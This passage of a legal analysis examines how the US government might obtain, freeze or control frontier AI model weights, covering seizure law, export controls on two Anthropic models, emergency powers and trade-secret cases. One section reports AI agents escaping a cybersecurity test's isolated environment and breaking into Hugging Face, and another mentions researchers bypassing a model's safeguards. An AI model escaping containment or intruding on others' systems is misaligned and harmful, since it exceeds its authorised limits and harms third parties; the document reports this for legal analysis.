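*United States v. Ganias* shows how long the government might keep such a copy. In 2003 Army investigators had a warrant for files about two clients of Stavros Ganias, a Connecticut accountant. They copied his computers' entire hard drives and by late 2004 had separated the files that the warrant covered, but they kept the rest. In 2006 tax investigators, who had begun to suspect Ganias himself, got a new warrant and searched the old copies for his personal records. A jury convicted him of tax evasion.

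In 2014 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in New York threw out Ganias's conviction, ruling that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by keeping the unrelated files for so long. The full court reinstated the conviction in 2016 because the agents had relied in good faith on the second warrant. It didn't decide whether they had been allowed to keep the files. It noted that investigators may need a complete copy to prove that nobody has altered the evidence, and that Ganias had never filed a motion for the files' return.

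A developer therefore cannot count on a court to make agents delete weights they no longer need. But the agents in *Ganias* did get a new warrant before they searched for something new, and that search was still for evidence. If an agency ran a stolen model to translate documents or find software flaws, it would be using the developer's product for free. A search warrant does not authorize that use, but the developer would have to find out about it before objecting.

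### What people have actually taken

The best-known prosecution over AI secrets concerned the infrastructure for training models. In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, on four counts of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* describes the expanded case, with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, meaning theft intended to benefit a foreign government.

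Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the later indictment. Google was therefore both the victim of the theft and the host of the stolen files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files covered Google's AI chips, a custom networking component, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. It does not list model weights. The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024 and his cloud accounts a week later.

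A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. In September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison for the trade-secret thefts, more than the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, so the evidence will have to be kept for some time.

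AI developers have also sued over secrets other than weights, mainly code and documents in the case of Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and a judge ordered him to surrender his devices and online accounts for inspection. The following month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited xAI's employees to get source code and information about data centers. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it didn't adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

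In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Here too the alleged target was what people knew, so none of these cases tested how a court would handle a working copy of a frontier model.

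### The 2026 break-ins by AI agents

Weights could also be evidence of what a model did. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Hugging Face contacted the FBI, though OpenAI has said that Reuters' account of the incident contained inaccuracies. OpenAI says it has also communicated with law enforcement. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). No federal prosecutor has publicly announced a criminal investigation or charges over the incident.

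A prosecution would be difficult because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorization. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reported that OpenAI had told its models to attempt "advanced exploitation" as part of the test, but the company says it meant the models to stay inside an isolated environment. Prosecutors would need to show that a person intended the break-in, and careless supervision probably wouldn't be enough.

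State investigations have used civil law. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law for material including its safety protocols and records of its models' behavior, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. California's attorney general also issued a subpoena, then sued in November, seeking changes to OpenAI's practices and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Public accounts of these demands don't mention weights. Australia, by contrast, considered whether agents that entered a government health-statistics site had committed a crime, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported.

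Investigators mostly want logs, because logs record what the agents did at the time. Running the same weights again might produce different actions, since a model's outputs are partly random and Hugging Face's systems have changed. The weights would be more useful for testing whether a model tends to behave this way. Two of the three models involved in the July hack were unreleased, so outsiders couldn't test them through hosted access. Even so, a court could order OpenAI to preserve the exact versions and let an expert test them on OpenAI's machines.

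Agencies can investigate without suspecting a crime. A senior official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that covers documents, written answers, testimony and "tangible things". A company has up to 20 days to ask the commission to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it. Courts usually do so if the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. A drive containing weights is arguably a tangible thing, but nobody has reported the FTC asking for one, and it could answer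 most questions about harm to consumers by using the model on the company's servers. The FTC can also make a company delete a model. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with its users' pictures.

### Compelled technical help and the Apple cases

Agents who have the weights may still need the developer's help to decrypt or run them. The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other lawful powers. It can support a search warrant, but it doesn't give the government an independent right to demand a model.

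In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under the All Writs Act requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialed. The Court considered whether the company was too far removed from the case, whether the order would burden it unreasonably, and whether the FBI needed its help. The company already used the same equipment for its own purposes, so the burden was small.

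The FBI asked for much more after two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone but not the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. Apple objected that the All Writs Act didn't let a court force it to create a product it considered dangerous, and estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government withdrew its request in March, after someone else helped it unlock the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order.

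A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had rejected a similar request in a drug case a month earlier. He held that courts couldn't use the Act to give the government a power that Congress had considered and not granted, and found that Apple was too far removed from the crime. The government appealed but dropped the case after it got the passcode. Neither case set a binding precedent.

An AI developer would have a weaker case than Apple did if the order only required it to decrypt a stolen file or supply the code to run it. The developer would be the victim of the crime and would already have the code, and the work might take an afternoon. An order to retrain a model without its safeguards would resemble the San Bernardino order much more closely, because engineers would have to make something the developer had chosen not to make. The government might also struggle to show that it needed the developer's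 help. Many outside engineers can retrain a model once they have its weights and the code to run it, whereas the iPhone would accept only software that Apple had signed.

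## Export-control orders and the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

An export control limits whom a company may supply without transferring anything to the government. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used such a control to bar foreigners from accessing two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for every customer. As far as public reports show, officials never asked for the weights.

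### How Commerce controls an item

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President broad authority over exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Unlike Title I of the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* points out. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, can require a license by publishing a rule, which binds everyone who handles the item, or by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a license.

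A letter takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish it, invite comments or consult other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review export license applications.

BIS had mostly used such letters for chips. In August 2022, for example, it required Nvidia to get a license before sending its best AI chips to China, and it put similar limits into a public rule that October.

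Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under these rules, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India on a work visa has exported them to India. Green card holders don't count as foreign persons.

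### What the June 12 letter required

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. Both are built on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required a license to export either model from the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. In the meantime, Anthropic could apply for licenses through the bureau's ordinary online portal.

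Commerce didn't publish the letter, so the first legal commentary relied on guesses about its basis. Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick had cited two provisions:

- 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, or be put to military-intelligence uses there.
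- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). He didn't specify which military-intelligence uses he meant. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

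### Why every customer lost access

Anthropic cut off Americans in the United States, even though the letter didn't restrict them, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the country.

Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, which send requests without anyone logging in to Anthropic. Anthropic sees a corporate account and can't tell whether the person behind a request is a citizen.

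Under 50 U.S.C. 4819, a willful violation of export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Even an accidental violation can bring civil penalties. A developer that verified its customers' identities in advance might be able to comply with a similar order by suspending access more narrowly, though it would also need its business customers to check their own staff.

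### The dispute over the safeguards

Both sides agree that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the finding was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's version of events, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after it refused. He described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

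Anthropic's first statement described a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company said every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. That would be strong evidence against the claim that Fable 5 posed a special danger, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

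The government hasn't published its evidence. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and that CAISI, Commerce's testing center, makes such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the old safeguards don't seem weak enough to justify a worldwide ban.

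The two accounts of the warning may be compatible. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The demand to pull the model could be the request that Sacks says Anthropic refused. Amodei spent part of the day on calls with senior officials, arguing that the bypass was narrow.

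### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organizations at more than 100. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed under export controls for four more days.

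Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The published terms do not mention delivering weights.

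### Whether using a hosted model exports anything

The letter had a sound legal basis where someone received the weights. Sending a copy to a data center abroad would be an ordinary export, and giving an employee on a work visa access to the weights file would probably be a deemed export. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export law, though he warns that keeping them from foreign staff could exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem.

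Ordinary customers receive only the model's answers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). All three opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology isn't a release, because such access reveals nothing.

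In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power an agency may already have.

The first of Commerce's two possible answers is distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a model and training an imitation on its replies. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this, so access can arguably transfer some of what the weights contain. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility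 of distillation shouldn't make every chat an export.

The second answer, which Rozenshtein raised, is that some of the model's replies are controlled technology. Working instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify, and the user receives them. This is the better argument, but it covers only dangerous replies, and most people use a model for other purposes. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop dangerous replies. Lutnick's letter also imposed the license requirement on the models, without mentioning particular outputs.

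The regulations exempt published software, which gave Anthropic another possible defense. But the main defense is that answering prompts doesn't hand over the model. If that is right, it is hard to argue that Anthropic published the model by answering prompts from the public.

### Whether Commerce needed a classification

Lutnick did not rely on 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights that Commerce had stopped enforcing, and he did not need to. Most items sold in the United States are not on the control list, but the export regulations still apply to them, and BIS can require a license for an unlisted item if it is going to a dangerous user. Section 744.22(b) covers "any item" subject to the regulations.

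The item still has to be a commodity, software or technology. If the models are technology, they have to be needed for some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify one. The regulatory definition lists "models" among the forms technology can take, but the firm traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, so its drafters can't have had AI in mind.

The bigger weakness is the order's breadth. Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in particular countries, but the license requirement also covered people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada. The government could argue that anyone with access might pass on dangerous outputs, which is a real risk with a hosted model. But the same reasoning would turn a rule about a few countries into a general power to require licenses for anything spies might find useful. Mayer Brown found no precedent for it.

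Lutnick's other ground has a procedural problem. According to the text on FindLaw, section 4817 allows interim controls, including by letter, on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires an interagency process with a period for public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process before he treated the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority he had to skip it. Nothing in the public record suggests that he followed it.

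BIS could have avoided some of these problems by publishing a temporary classification. It has a category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent entry, and in January 2020 it used the category for AI software that analyzes satellite images. Mayer Brown suggested using 0Y521 for frontier models so that developers would know which capabilities worried the government. Such a rule would still have left open whether hosted use is an export.

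### How little a court could review

Companies normally challenge a federal agency's decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts most export decisions from that law. Anthropic therefore couldn't have won simply by showing that Haiku 4.5 could do what Fable 5 did.

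The only claims left to a company are that an order violates the Constitution or that officials acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld a similar exemption in an earlier export law, partly because courts could still hear such claims. Claims that officials exceeded their powers seldom succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said such a claim requires an agency to have acted "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute, and compared it to a Hail Mary pass.

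A developer would probably have to argue that using a hosted model is so clearly not an export that Commerce had no power over it. The developer could add that Congress wrote the comment period into section 4817 itself, so the general exemption doesn't excuse Commerce from it. These arguments are reasonable, but a judge might find "release" ambiguous enough to defeat them.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23. Legion has employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's claim that the directive exceeded the Act. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the suit, which left the court little to block, and no ruling on the directive's legality appears to have followed. Commerce can therefore try the same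 legal theory again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

### Whether the enforcement powers reach the weights

The June order only denied other people access to the models. Officials would have to use the Act's enforcement powers to obtain anything from a developer.

Some of these powers concern information. 50 U.S.C. 4820 lets Commerce inspect and obtain "books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the Act, and subpoena testimony and documents. A Bureau of Industry and Security regulation also lets the bureau's agents demand records, such as invoices, shipping papers and technical documentation, for "inspection and copying". A developer could object, as it could under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, that a working model isn't a record. Investigators trying to find out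 whether a company had broken the June order would learn far more from access logs and lists of employees than from the weights.

The seizure power fits model weights more closely. Commerce can "inspect, search, detain, seize" items "in any form" that are subject to controls. If weights are technology, as BIS maintained in 2025, the government doesn't need to argue that they are a document or a physical product. Lutnick's letter placed the two models under control, which arguably exposed their weights to inspection and seizure too.

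But officials can use the power only to enforce the Act. If an employee were about to board a flight to Singapore with an unlicensed copy of the weights on a drive, agents could detain the drive, which would give the government custody of that copy. Taking a copy from a developer that was obeying the order would be much harder to justify. Seizing one copy also wouldn't prevent the developer from exporting the others, so enforcement would be a reason to seize every copy, which would give the government exclusive control. A judge would want strong evidence of planned violations before allowing that, and agents would normally need a warrant to search a data center.

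A lawful seizure doesn't make the government the owner. The Act's forfeiture clause covers only "tangible items", so it applies more clearly to a drive than to the file on it, and the government must return the property if the owner isn't found guilty of a violation. Forfeiture must also follow the civil procedures in section 981 of title 18, which let owners contest it. Section 4820 doesn't authorize an agency to run a seized model for its own purposes.

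## Emergency and wartime powers to take over property

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring a national emergency only activates powers that Congress has written into other statutes, and the President has to name the ones he plans to use. Some of those statutes, and a few others that depend on war or national security needs, let the government freeze or take over property. They mostly cover foreign property, factories and communications equipment, so they fit a US developer's model weights poorly.

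### What declaring an emergency does

The U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* (2018) bars the President from using an emergency power until he specifies the legal provision that authorizes it. He can do that in the emergency declaration or in an executive order, which he must publish and send to Congress. Three days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush declared an emergency and listed nine sections of law, mostly about military personnel. A developer that received an emergency demand for its weights could start by checking which statute the President had named.

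An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and he can keep renewing it. President Trump renewed the 2001 emergency in 2018. Congress can end an emergency sooner by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution.

When an emergency ends, officials must stop using the powers that depended on it, as the Justice Department (2016) noted in a legal opinion. But they might not have to return what they had already obtained. The Act preserves some actions from before the emergency ended, and an agency could argue that taking delivery of the weights was one of them.

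### Freezing property under IEEPA

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, is the basis for most US economic sanctions. According to a count that Bullock and colleagues cite, it was the sole or main statute used in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

The President can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to control property only if the emergency concerns an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the property. The President also can't use an emergency declared over one threat to deal with another. In April 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, and President Biden's 2023 AI order relied on it to make US cloud companies identify their foreign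 customers. That emergency might cover an order to stop foreign hackers from stealing weights, but it would not cover an order to give the Pentagon a model without usage restrictions.

If both links exist, the President can block, or freeze, the property. The owner keeps title but can't sell, move or use it without a license. A blocked model would stay on the developer's servers and nobody could run it, but the government wouldn't gain a copy. Since 2001 the President has been able to block property while an investigation is under way.

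Custody would require a different part of the law. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* also allows the President to "direct and compel" a transfer of the property, which officials could read as permission to order a transfer to a federal agency. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) offers some support for this reading. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld orders that made American banks transfer frozen Iranian assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. But those assets belonged to Iran, and the transfers were part of a deal to free American hostages and return much of the money, so the US government wasn't taking Iran's property for itself.

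In 2001, Congress also added a separate clause to IEEPA that lets the government confiscate property during armed hostilities. It would hardly have needed to do so if the President could already use the power to "direct and compel" to take property for an agency. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs is another reason to doubt that judges would read the statute's general verbs so broadly.

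### Whether a US developer's weights have a foreign interest

**Investors.** Frontier developers have raised money from foreign funds; Anthropic's investors include Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. A shareholder does not normally own the company's property, but Treasury's sanctions regulations define an interest in property as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court in Chicago let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners stood to benefit from them, even though the charity legally owned them.

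On that reasoning, a foreign investor's share of the profits might count as an interest in the weights. The statute doesn't require the investor to be hostile or the stake to be large. However, almost every large American company has some foreign shareholders, so this reading would turn a sanctions law into a power over most of the economy. In practice, Treasury automatically treats a company's property as blocked only when sanctioned persons own at least half of the company.

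A foreign customer with hosted access has a contract, which is property under the sanctions regulations. The President could cancel or restrict that contract, and with it the customer's access, but the customer has no claim to the weights. The link to the weights would be much stronger if a foreign company had paid for a custom model and owned part of the result.

If a developer stores model weights in a data center abroad, a foreign landlord may own the building and the servers, but the developer still owns the weights file. Storage abroad would matter more if the contract gave the landlord some right over the data, for instance as security for unpaid bills. Even then, there might be no foreign interest in the copies held in the United States.

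Even if there were a foreign interest of some kind, the government would still have to connect its demand to the foreign threat. For example, if officials feared that a foreign investor was passing secrets to its home government, they could order the investor to sell its stake, or they could cut off its access to information. Taking the weights from the developer wouldn't address that problem.

### Information, records and confiscation

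IEEPA does not let the President regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". In 2020 two federal trial judges relied partly on this exemption to stop the Trump administration from restricting TikTok. Weights might qualify, but the statute's examples are things people read, watch or listen to, such as films and news feeds. Bullock and colleagues considered it unclear whether the exemption covers sending weights overseas.

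The exemption has an exception for some materials that export law already controls, but the exception refers to two sections that Congress repealed in 2018. A developer could argue that the repeal ended the exception, and the government would reply that newer export controls replaced those sections. In any case, the exemption concerns imports and exports, so it might defeat a ban on sending weights abroad but would give a developer little help against an order to deliver a copy to an office in Virginia.

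The President can also demand sworn reports about property with a foreign interest, along with "records, contracts, letters, memoranda, or other papers". These would reveal who has invested in a developer and where it keeps copies of its weights. This power is a weaker basis for demanding the weights themselves than section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which at least mentions inspecting property. A company that violates an IEEPA order faces a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The company can challenge the order in court, but the government may show the judge classified evidence without disclosing it to the company.

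The confiscation clause gives the President the most power. When the United States is in armed hostilities, or a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it, the President can take ownership of property belonging to foreigners who planned, aided or took part in the hostilities. He can give the property to any agency to hold, use or sell. Bush used the clause on March 20, 2003, to confiscate Iraqi government funds in American accounts, which he planned to spend on Iraq's reconstruction.

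A US developer's weights are outside this clause because they don't belong to a foreign attacker. The clause could cover the weights of an enemy country's AI company if they were stored on an American cloud server. The government would then own that copy and could run it, though the company would presumably keep other copies at home.

### Orders and plant seizures under the Selective Service Act

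The President can place orders under Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the 1948 law behind the military draft, without a foreign interest, war or declared emergency. The section, codified as *Utilization of industry* (50 U.S.C. 3816), requires the President to determine that prompt delivery of certain "articles or materials" is in the interest of national security. Congress must also have authorized buying them exclusively for the armed forces or for the nuclear weapons program. An order meant to let the Commerce Department test a model would therefore fail.

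The company must give the order whatever priority the President sets and fill it within the time he allows. If the company refuses, he can "take immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility" it has and operate that facility to produce what the government ordered. The government must pay fair compensation for the goods and rent for the plant. Anyone who willfully refuses to carry out the order commits a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

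Under Section 18, a plant counts as capable of producing an article it has never made if the President finds that it "can be readily converted" to do so. A developer therefore couldn't refuse an order under that section merely because it had never sold copies of its weights. Title I of the Defense Production Act leaves open whether a developer could refuse on that ground.

A developer could still dispute whether a model is an "article", a term the Act doesn't define. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant material things and excluded digital files sent over the internet. That ruling doesn't control the meaning of a different statute, but both laws predate commercial software. The Pentagon might try to avoid the problem by ordering a drive containing the weights. Section 18 doesn't mention services, as Title I does, so it fits hosted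 access even less well than it fits a copy of the weights.

A data center is easier to describe as a "facility" than as a "plant", though a court might decide that "facility" covers only places that make physical goods. The government could respond that a data center produces models when it trains them. But the President can take only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order, and many developers rent their computing from cloud companies. If Anthropic refused an order, for example, section 18 wouldn't let officials take over an Amazon data center where Claude was running unless Amazon had also refused a separate order. Officials would also need the encryption keys and people who knew how the system worked.

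Section 18 is also slow for large purchases. If an order requires payments over $25 million, the President must notify the armed services committees and wait through 60 days of a congressional session. The law also lets either house veto the order, but the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of that kind in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The waiting period is probably still valid. A permanent copy of a frontier model would almost certainly cost more than $25 million, since training GPT-4 alone reportedly cost three times that.

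No President appears to have seized a plant under section 18, though its 1940 predecessor supported many seizures during the Second World War, often over labor disputes. In January 1991, just before the Gulf War, President George H.W. Bush delegated the power to place orders.

A similar power, *Industrial mobilization* (10 U.S.C. 4882), applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It has no $25 million threshold, and it covers "products", which describes weights better than "articles" does. If a company refuses an order, the President can take over a plant equipped to make arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". The War Department took over the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in 1918 under an earlier version of the law. In a major war, this is probably the most useful power for obtaining an American company's weights.

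### Radio stations, wires and data centers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) lets the President shut down communications equipment or put it under government control. The rules differ between radio and wire.

A declared national emergency is enough to invoke the radio power, which covers radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. The language on devices comes from a 1951 amendment aimed at equipment that might help an enemy navigate. Bullock and colleagues note that many modern computers technically fit the statutory description of these devices, but that servers communicating through fiber-optic cable may not. They doubt that courts would apply the section to AI and call such a use completely unprecedented. They also write that the radio power has never been used, but a Federal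 Register order on the use and control of radio stations took effect on December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The power over wire communications is a closer match for a data center, which sends its answers over cables. It requires a war or threat of war and expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends. Congress added it in 1942 because the authority President Wilson had used to take over the telephone and telegraph systems in 1918 was, according to a congressional report, "no longer in force".

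The President could argue that a model's servers are "apparatus and equipment" of a wire communication facility. A developer would answer that, like a bank, it uses a communications network but doesn't operate one. Even if the government won, the section would let it use the equipment, with compensation to the owner, but doesn't say that officials may keep a copy of a file stored there. Officials who only wanted to stop a dangerous model from running could close the facility instead, but that wouldn't give them the weights.

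Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, rejected both IEEPA and the Communications Act as grounds for compulsory government review of new models, because courts would probably not accept readings that stretched the statutes so far. Taking custody of the weights would stretch them further than requiring review would.

### The requisition power that Congress let lapse

Title II of the original Defense Production Act was much better suited to taking weights. It let the President requisition equipment and supplies, along with the materials or facilities needed to make or operate them. He first had to find that the defense need was immediate, that no other source would do, and that the government had exhausted every other way to get the property on fair terms. The owner received just compensation.

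Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says Congress let Title II of the Defense Production Act expire in 1953, along with the titles on wages and prices, labor disputes and credit. Under Title II, weights might have qualified as supplies, and the government wouldn't have had to present its demand as an ordinary purchase order. But it would have had to show why hosted access or a negotiated license wasn't enough.

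The lapse of the requisition power makes it harder to find such a power in the titles that remain. Congress treated buying with priority and taking by force as separate powers, with separate conditions, and kept only the first. The lapse isn't conclusive, because Congress let a temporary wartime power expire as the Korean War was ending and didn't vote on software or any other particular kind of property. But a President who wants a company's product in peacetime now has to order it and pay for it, unless Congress restores the power to requisition it.

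### Proposals for public ownership or a new custody power

The proposals that attracted the most attention in 2026 were about owning AI companies. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest developers. The tax would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Days later, President Trump said his team would "look into" giving the public a stake in AI companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, objected that other countries would distrust a company partly owned by the US government, much as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei.

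Owning shares in an AI company wouldn't entitle the government to copy its model weights. Even a majority shareholder would have to work through the board, whose directors also have duties to the other shareholders. But a board that the government had helped choose might agree, without a formal demand, to deliver a copy that no existing law could compel.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to giving the government custody of model weights. It would make developers of the most advanced systems join an Energy Department testing program and hand over requested materials, which could include model weights. Developers that didn't comply couldn't deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to give Congress options for managing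 superintelligence, including nationalization. Because the bill names weights, it would avoid most of the arguments over whether words like "articles" and "materials" cover them. It could also give one department copies of several competitors' best models.

Other writers want more government involvement without calling for a takeover. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility. In *Locked Down*, Leicht considers greater state control inevitable but warns that it could give control of frontier AI to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He favors security measures that also distribute some of the power.

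### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Foreign link needed | What the government can take | Past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, blocking and compelled transfers | Declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Yes, a foreign interest in the property | Normally nothing, since blocking freezes property in place; compelled delivery to an agency is doubtful | Most US sanctions; Iranian assets from 1979 |
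| IEEPA, confiscation | Armed hostilities or a foreign attack | Yes, the property must belong to a foreigner involved | Full ownership | Iraqi government funds, 2003 |
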